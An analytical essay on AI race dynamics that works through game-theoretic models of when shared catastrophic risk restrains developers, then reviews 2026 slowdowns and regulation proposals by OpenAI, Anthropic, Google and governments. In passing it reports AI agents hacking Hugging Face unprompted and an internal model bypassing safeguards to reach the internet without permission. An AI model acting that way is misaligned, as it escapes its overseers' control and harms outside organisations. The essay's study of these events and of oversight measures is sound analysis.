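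The curse explains the start of an AI race better than its continuation. The first company to build something dangerous may be the one that most underestimates the danger, but later companies can join because the race is happening anyway, as Musk said he did. One optimist can also spoil a pause that needs everyone to take part, even if the rest judge the danger correctly.

If the developers do have the same aims and differ only in their estimates, sharing their evidence could make them much more cautious. When five people in the model act separately, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is 58 per cent. If they averaged their estimates and acted on the result, it would be about 1 per cent. But averaging reduces only errors that differ from person to person. If self-interest made all five overestimate the action's value by 1, the chance of the harmful action would be 50 per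 cent with averaging and 97 per cent if they acted separately.

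## When a shared danger stops a race, according to formal models

Even if the developers pooled their evidence and agreed that the danger was large, they might not slow down, because each would have to consider what difference its own restraint would make. Philosophers and economists have modeled this problem mathematically since at least 2013, with conflicting results. In most of the models, a greater danger makes rivals more careful. In one, it has no effect on them, except that a developer who trusts only itself hurries even more.

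A short calculation accounts for much of the conflict.

### Why only the added risk counts

In a simple model, a developer decides whether to join a race against a rival that will build a powerful AI regardless. The rival's AI causes a catastrophe with probability q. If the developer joins, that probability rises by d, the developer's added risk. Surviving is worth w to the developer if it joined and r if it stayed out, and it loses L in a catastrophe either way.

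Joining is worth (1 − q − d)w − (q + d)L, and staying out is worth (1 − q)r − qL. The term qL is in both, so it drops out of the comparison, and joining pays if

(1 − q)(w − r) > d(w + L).

The left side is what the developer gains by taking part, multiplied by the chance that the rival's AI does no harm. The right side is the added risk multiplied by everything that would be lost in a catastrophe. L affects the comparison only through d.

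Let q be 20 per cent, w be 1 and r be 0.5, so the left side is 0.4. If L is 10, the developer should join as long as its added risk, d, is below 3.6 per cent (0.4/11). If L is 100, the limit is 0.4 per cent. Fear of a worse catastrophe therefore restrains a developer who thinks it would add to the risk. But if d is zero, the developer should join however large L is.

If d is negative, greater fear of a catastrophe is a reason to join. Suppose a developer would rather stay out (w is 0.5 and r is 1) but thinks its careful work would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. By the same formula, it should join only if L, its loss from a catastrophe, is above 19.5. Amodei believes that Anthropic lowers the total risk, so d is negative for him, and telling him that the danger is worse than he thought might only make him keener to take part.

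All this assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed. The published models differ mainly in what they put in place of that assumption.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

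A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of the catastrophe, L, affects the model through e, which in the terms of the earlier calculation is (w − r)/(w + L). If w is 1 and r is 0.5, e is about 0.045 when L is 10 and about 0.005 when L is 100. A worse disaster therefore makes it matter less who wins, so the teams are more careful.

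How careful the teams are also depends on what they know. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, its safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

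The table gives the average risk of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas. A low μ means cutting corners matters more than skill.

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
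| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge gains little, on average, by cutting a precaution, and it would bear the added risk in every race it was going to win anyway. A team that knows a rival is just behind also knows that the cut might decide the race. More information is generally worse, but the last row shows an exception. When enmity is fairly low and cutting corners does a lot to help a team win, it is safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

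In the first case, where everyone's capability is known, lowering e to 0.045 cuts the risk from 42 per cent to about 2 per cent. So in this model, teams that agree on how terrible a disaster would be become much more careful, even though each still wants to win.

Sharing the prize has a similar effect. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model firms that promise in advance to give part of their profits to charity if they win. Suppose the winner gives away half, and each firm minds the money going to charity a fifth as much as it would mind a disaster. By their formulas, this lowers e from 1 to 0.56. In the first case above, where everyone's capability is known, the risk falls from 42 to 25 per cent.

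If the firms promise that the winner will give away half its winnings, each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49, because it is more likely to survive and loses less if a rival wins. Bova and colleagues found that firms have the most to gain from such a promise when the competition is most dangerous, so a selfish firm might sign. Getting the winner to pay is harder, since a company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might be able to ignore the courts.

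### When the shared loss cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) has the most pessimistic result. In its model, two states compete to deploy AGI first. Deploying costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first state to deploy wins a prize, V, and in the simplest version the second gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose L.

The first state can therefore expect πV − (1 − π)L − I, and the second can expect −(1 − π)L. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels, and going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, regardless of the size of L.

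Suppose the AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, I is 1 and V is 3. If L is 10, the expected payoff is −0.6 for the first state and −2 for the second. The first state expects to lose by deploying, but it would expect to lose more if its rival deployed instead. If L is 100, the payoffs are −18.6 and −20. The gap is 1.4 in both cases, so the tenfold increase in L does not reduce the incentive to deploy first.

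Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a state would deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.75 when L is 10 and from 1.25 to 26.25 when L is 100, so it widens as the danger grows.

The incentive to race is stronger if a state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If the state thinks its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 per cent, going first lowers the chance of losing L by 5 percentage points. This adds 0.05L to the value of going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If L is 100, the premium is 5, which is enough for the state to accept the cost of deploying its AI even if doing so brought it no prize.

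Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow such a race, because it would only persuade the states that L was large. To slow it, governments would have to change the payoffs. They could require the state that deploys first to post a deposit, which it would lose if its AI hadn't passed an independent safety check. But the deposit would have to be twice L to align that state's choice with both states' interests, and nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. Alternatively, governments could share the prize. In the example, the second state would need 40 per cent of it if L were 10, and 49 per cent if L were 100.

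*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms also leads them to put a larger share into speed.

Tan's cancellation is the case where d is zero. Each state assumes that if it doesn't deploy its AI, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous one. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can hope for peace, so the harm a war would do deters it from striking.

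But two states would also be safe if both held back from deploying AI, and Tan's comparison between going first and going second omits that outcome. Tan replies that the model describes the end of a race already under way, when the rival's acceleration is the default. That focus is reasonable, but it makes the result much narrower than a general claim that fear doesn't deter. Tan also expects that the leader would go back to weighing the danger if reliable monitoring showed the rival to be a long way from deploying. The danger may therefore cancel out of the leader's decision only in the last few weeks of a race, and not in the years before.

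### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues found restraint possible under more conditions. In their model, one of two states is ahead in the race to superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe.

Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and each state loses the same amount, L, in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, and when it is at its maximum of 1, the loser gets nothing. The outcome also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on how much uncertainty there is about what building superintelligence would take. More uncertainty makes it more likely that the state that is behind wins by luck.

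The table shows what their formulas imply when the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low.

| L, as a multiple of the value of winning | Evenly matched states | Leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Only the state behind races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

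In the model's Preemption world, both states race, and in its Safe Harmony world, both pause. Either outcome is possible in the Trust world, which is named for the trust dilemma the states face. In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader can risk being careful, and the state behind sees this as its chance to get ahead.

L matters because racing adds to the risk even when the rival is racing too. If a state pauses while an evenly matched rival races, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its win would put nobody in danger. If it races as well, it loses that chance of a safe win, which raises the total risk from 12.3 to 15 per cent.

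Two evenly matched states will each pause regardless of what the other does only if L is at least 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers this threshold to 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 instead, the threshold drops to 5.9. So anything that made second place more bearable would help in this model too, as sharing the prize does in the others.

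It is generous to assume that a state could pause, win anyway and face no risk. The 15 per cent risk is also an assumption. If it were 5 per cent and nothing else changed, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause only if L were at least 2.9, rather than 1.6. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would unfold over time and might involve more than two states, and that the governments might disagree about the cost of losing control.

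The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Anyone can check the algebra, but there is more reason for caution about the paper's further claim that fear of AI is rising and a moratorium may be closer than people assume, since some of the evidence is the institute's own open letter and polling.

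### How two selfish firms can hold each other back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them. The firms in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the victims, restraint would be easier.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past development, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually exceed it.

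The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold it is positive, and it may grow as the frontier gets further ahead. A firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Racing therefore makes a firm's profits grow at a rate of α and its rival's shrink at a rate of β. Since α is greater than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Pacing means advancing with the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk of disaster.

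Suppose, for illustration, that α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent, g is one half, and the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. If both pace, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profits. If both race, profits grow by 10 per cent a year, but the hazard lowers the value of future profits, as a higher discount rate would. The table assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

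| Yearly hazard | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 10 | 12.5 | Race |
| 7% | 50% | 10 | 8.3 | Race or pace |
| 12% | 70% | 10 | 5.9 | Pace |

The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 per cent here, and (1 − g)α, which is 10 per cent.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms do better by racing than by pacing together. Each can also secure that better result alone, because a firm that starts level and races can never fall behind, so no promise to pace for ever could hold. The firms race even though they agree that there is a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, and their racing doesn't depend on mistrust or mistakes.

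Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but a firm facing a rival that will never slow down does best by racing. This is like a trust dilemma, except that the firms can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different figures, in which a firm with a small lead slows down, its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. The loss is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to deter the leader from slowing down. If the rival slowed down after catching up, the leader would earn more by slowing down than by racing from the beginning.

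Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In the example, the leader gives up 10 percentage points of yearly growth and avoids a 12 per cent hazard until the rival catches up. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always race.

When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Firms that are level but already above the threshold pause until safety catches up, provided that this won't take too long. They would wait for up to about 20 months with a hazard of 7 per cent, and for almost four years with a hazard of 12 per cent. If safety needed longer than that, they would race on, because the models they had already built would stay dangerous throughout the pause while profits stood still. Firms willing to pace from the start may therefore refuse to stop once they are too far ahead of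 safety.

The threat that both firms will race forever if either speeds up can be enough to keep them both pacing. This threat is credible as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, because racing is then each firm's best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under this condition, the threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. This holds even if the two firms have quite different profits.

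Each of these firms wants to profit at the other's expense, and neither cares what happens to the other or to the public. They still hold back, because each has something of its own to lose and expects the other to respond. Restraint therefore doesn't always require shared motives.

But the two firms can also cooperate in a way that puts everyone else at risk. If a firm's profits grow fast enough while it races, both firms can do better by taking turns advancing into danger than by pacing.

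### Safety research, patience and secrecy

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier, because a firm gives up less growth by staying on a threshold that moves quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent. Firms facing a hazard of 3 per cent, which previously had to race, could then pace if they trusted each other, and firms facing 7 per cent would no longer race. But if the hazard starts at zero and climbs steadily with distance from the threshold, a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

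Patience matters when the danger builds up over time. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points with each year of racing. To compare this with the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. For two firms that discount the future at 15 per cent a year, the effective hazard is 9.6 per cent, so they could pace. For two firms that discount at 50 per cent, it is 4.2 per cent, which is below the lower cutoff, so they race. Both pairs believe the same things about the danger, but the impatient pair care less about the later years, when most of the danger comes.

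Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. During that lag, a firm could race in secret and build a lead that its rival would never make up. With a constant hazard of 5.5 per cent, just above the lower cutoff, pacing can last only if the lag is about a year or less. At 7 per cent the lag can be up to 4.7 years, and above the upper cutoff it can be any length.

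A firm might therefore gain by letting others see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through embedded evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR. In their argument, even a firm that isn't public-spirited has a reason to do so, because this visibility makes its rival willing to slow down.

The firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is and how quickly the hazard rises above it, but real developers know neither. Safety also advances by itself in the model, whereas real AI companies do much of the safety research and could choose to do more. Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real companies, so we can't tell which side of either cutoff they are on.

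### If stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked if he would favour a pause, provided he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (July 2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordinating would be hard.

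In the July model, a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms stop. While the risk is low, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, the firm stops if its rival stops, as Hassabis and Amodei say they would.

If one firm has already stopped, the other should continue for as long as the percentage gain in its profits from further development exceeds the percentage risk of disaster. For example, it should continue if another year would raise its profits by 8 per cent at a 5 per cent risk, but stop if the year would raise them by only 4 per cent. If both firms are still racing when the gain no longer exceeds the risk, both stop, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see that it is the only one left and stop too.

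This depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If firms find out slowly enough, a race that ends in certain disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would be exposed for too long before its rival followed.

Whether a shared danger stops a race also depends on each firm trusting the other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where two rational firms would both be willing to stop immediately, but each thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

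Faster monitoring can at first make it harder for two firms to stop racing. A firm that will find out fairly quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. When trust is moderate, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped immediately. Even faster monitoring restores that equilibrium.

### Why the models disagree

Tan's states ignore the size of the catastrophe because neither can influence the other's choice. In the first calculation, where q is 20 per cent, w is 1, r is 0.5 and d is zero, the developer likewise joins however large L is if the rival's choice is fixed. But suppose that both stopping would be worth 0.5 to the developer, and that there is some chance, f, that the rival would stop if the developer did.

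Racing is worth 0.8 − 0.2L. Holding back is worth 0.5 if the rival follows and 0.4 − 0.2L if it doesn't, so it is the better choice when

f > 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.2L).

If L is 10, the developer should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 19 per cent chance that its rival would follow. If L is 100, a 2 per cent chance is enough. Fear of the shared danger, which had cancelled out, affects the decision again as soon as one side's restraint might lead the other to hold back. A developer estimating its added risk should therefore include the effect of its decision on its rivals.

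At the very end of a race, f may be zero, as Tan assumes. Before then, AI companies watch each other closely, release new AI systems every few months and can change speed, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's September model. But a company that thought one more step would give its rival permanent control would have good reason to treat the race as nearly over. The developers might then disagree about which model described their race, even if they agreed about the danger.

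The models also seem to contradict each other about the effect of information. Knowing more raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model but mostly lowers it in Fudenberg and Koh's, partly because the competitors learn different things. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close their rivals are, but they choose their precautions only once and can't respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they learn that a rival has sped up or stopped.

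An inspector inside a rival company could report that the rival had slowed down, which would make restraint easier, or that it was a month from overtaking, which could set off a sprint. Tan expects such a sprint when monitoring shows that a rival is about to deploy. Inspectors might do more good if they reported only whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, though even that would be hard to report without revealing roughly how far the company had got.

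Self-interest doesn't always restrain firms. In the September model, pacing lasts only if every firm prefers it to a race. A firm that cares about money and one that cares about curing disease can both pace, as long as each would lose enough of what it wants in a disaster. But if one of them values the prize so highly that it would rather have both firms race than both pace, the other can't hold it back by threatening to race.

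## What the slowdowns of July to December 2026 show about the three explanations

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed some training but kept releasing new models. Their behavior in those months is a rough test of why they had been racing.

If developers raced because they wanted the prize so much, they should have delayed only things that would lose them few customers and little of their lead. If they raced because they couldn't rely on one another, each should have made its restraint depend on what its rivals did, and shown more restraint as they became easier to check. If they had never really agreed about the danger, they should have slowed down when new evidence appeared, even if doing so would lose them as many customers and as much of their lead as before, and rivals were still as hard to check.

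These predictions overlap, because evidence of danger can also change what a company gains by racing. An AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers may frighten its developer, but may also put off customers and attract investigators.

### From the July incidents to Amodei's essay

By 17 July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but not on Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). By the end of the month, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI systems had hacked into other organisations (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The three leaders had therefore backed outside testing before either disclosure.

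The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, also from July, asked for help in developing "technical and governance tools" for pacing, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to a headline listed in The AI Daily Brief. Their endorsement committed the companies to little, since the letter asked for tools and didn't oblige anyone to use them. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier* compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Under that definition, a company could agree to pacing and continue at its present speed.

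On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

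Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August 2026 to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. They also had no inspectors to report what each was doing, so each eased off knowing little about the other's work.

The short lull ended on 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Within days the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for slowdowns and arguing that AI laboratories couldn't deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *openai scientist warns ai could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*.

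In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for thinking that developers had to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like that could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

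He also explained why he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the current models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind about what a delay would achieve as well as about how urgent the danger was.

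Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but Amodei wrote that limits on the rate of progress would need the whole industry to take part, and in some cases the government's help to make them legal.

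According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI, too, would admit independent evaluators. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, but in Alberto's account only Altman made a commitment. But three days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

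Altman's quick reply is what we would expect from a company that will take a step if its rival does. But he was matching a promise to let inspectors in, and neither company had yet promised to train its models more slowly.

### What they held back and what they released

Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had bypassed its safeguards and got onto the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Brockman said the company paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects for a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

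On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. This may have cost more than delaying a training run, because OpenAI had already paid to build the model and was about to start selling it. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra. By 18 November it had also listed GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Customers who would have bought 6.1 had to wait about seven weeks for 6.2.

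Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* from Tech Trenches, a newsletter that is scathing about the company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a weak source and was hostile to Amodei's proposals. The same article quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement was one of the two things that had convinced Amodei to slow down.

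| Company | Paused, delayed or withheld | Released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training in August and September; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (by 18 November) |
| Anthropic | Some training in August; the next model's pretraining; general release of new frontier models | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| Google | No known pause in training | Four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to 18 November) |

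*The Washington Post* also reported that leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite their public calls to slow down, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. A release in September doesn't prove that a company was still training at full speed that month, because it may have finished the model months before. A pause in training would show up in the releases of 2027.

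### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic first mentioned its delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. Tech Trenches quotes the company as saying that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect the model against theft. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. It raised $81 billion, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

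Eleven days later, Amodei announced the delay again in his second essay, this time saying it would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He also introduced a trial rule that Anthropic must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports these details in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

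Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. But METR, the nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, spent 12 August to 29 October inside the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year but kept the doubled rate for the other 46, it would still get about 1.8 times as far as in the previous year (2 × 46/52).

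Even that exaggerates the delay, since smaller research projects continued and, by Amodei's account, will make up some of the lost time. The loss of staff from capabilities work would be harder to recover. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, monitoring and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees were moving.

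Slowing down may even be profitable. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 per cent of it went on serving paying customers, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. The other $6.5 billion went on training, research, free users and other things. A company that trains less can use more of its computers to serve paying customers. It benefits less if rivals use the time to produce a better model and take those customers away.

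Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is poor evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* noted that the shares had fallen the week before, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Anyone who had read the prospectus also knew about the delay already.

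### What the companies asked for

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, but Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend the wait. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) interprets this to mean that one company can ruin a voluntary pledge by breaking it.

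Anthropic's wait is 14 days, but it would accept 60 to 90 if its rivals had to wait too. This gap is probably the best evidence of distrust from these months. But Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment, so the company may lengthen the wait anyway. A cynic could also say that asking for a law commits Anthropic to nothing until Congress passes one.

Amodei's proposals had become tougher quickly. In October Anthropic was still circulating the draft bill that Nathan Calvin criticised. The draft let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. By 30 November Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block a model that had passed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards, even if nobody had identified an imminent danger. He may have become more worried in those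 six weeks. But critics had also attacked the draft, and Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely. If Anthropic expected Congress to act, it had good reason to offer its own version first.

OpenAI's statement of the same day proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. But Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

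OpenAI did suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On 22 November Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. He admitted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing the scores "at a real cost to itself".

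A company might do this if it wanted to slow down together with its rivals and knew that somebody had to share information first. But OpenAI calculated the scores itself, so a suspicious rival would need an outsider to confirm them. OpenAI's leaders were suspicious too. They complained that they couldn't tell whether other labs kept to comparable standards, and gave the September pause as an example. They had paused anyway, but the uncertainty may have made the pause shorter.

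David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, saw a different motive. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators and small ones can't (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026, reprinting an Axios column). If he is right, the proposed rules would cost Anthropic less than they cost its competitors, and the company could gain from restraint without being more afraid of AI or less trusting.

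### What the governments did

Trump rejected the slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. According to Alberto, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI, which the Americans named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

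On 29 September the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to police themselves. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, so it may eventually help companies check on one another.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed it on 30 November. People with very different plans could support such a pact, as they could the extinction statement of 2023. Axios' columnists wrote on 2 December that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

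The governments had seen the same incidents as the companies and took only steps that left them free to race, such as a hotline. This suggests that they cared too much about winning to slow down, and Trump more or less said so. But a hotline is also a sensible first step for two states that distrust each other and might later want to agree to more.

### How the explanations fare

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits the main events.

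| Event | Different stakes | Lack of trust | Thin agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training after its agents misbehaved | Partly fits | Fits badly | Fits well |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining without an incident | Fits if the delay was cheap | Fits badly | Partly fits |
| Both kept releasing models | Fits well | Fits well | Partly fits |
| Anthropic waits 14 days alone but wants 60 to 90 for everyone | Partly fits | Fits well | Fits badly |
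| Google released four models after its leader backed pacing | Fits well | Fits well | Partly fits |
| Governments took only voluntary steps | Fits well | Fits well | Fits badly |

New evidence best explains the timing of the slowdowns. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, paused more after an agent got onto the internet, and shelved a model when OpenAI researchers objected to its behavior. Amodei named the evidence that had changed his mind. Better verification can't have caused these pauses, because nobody had a reliable way to check on a rival when the pauses began.

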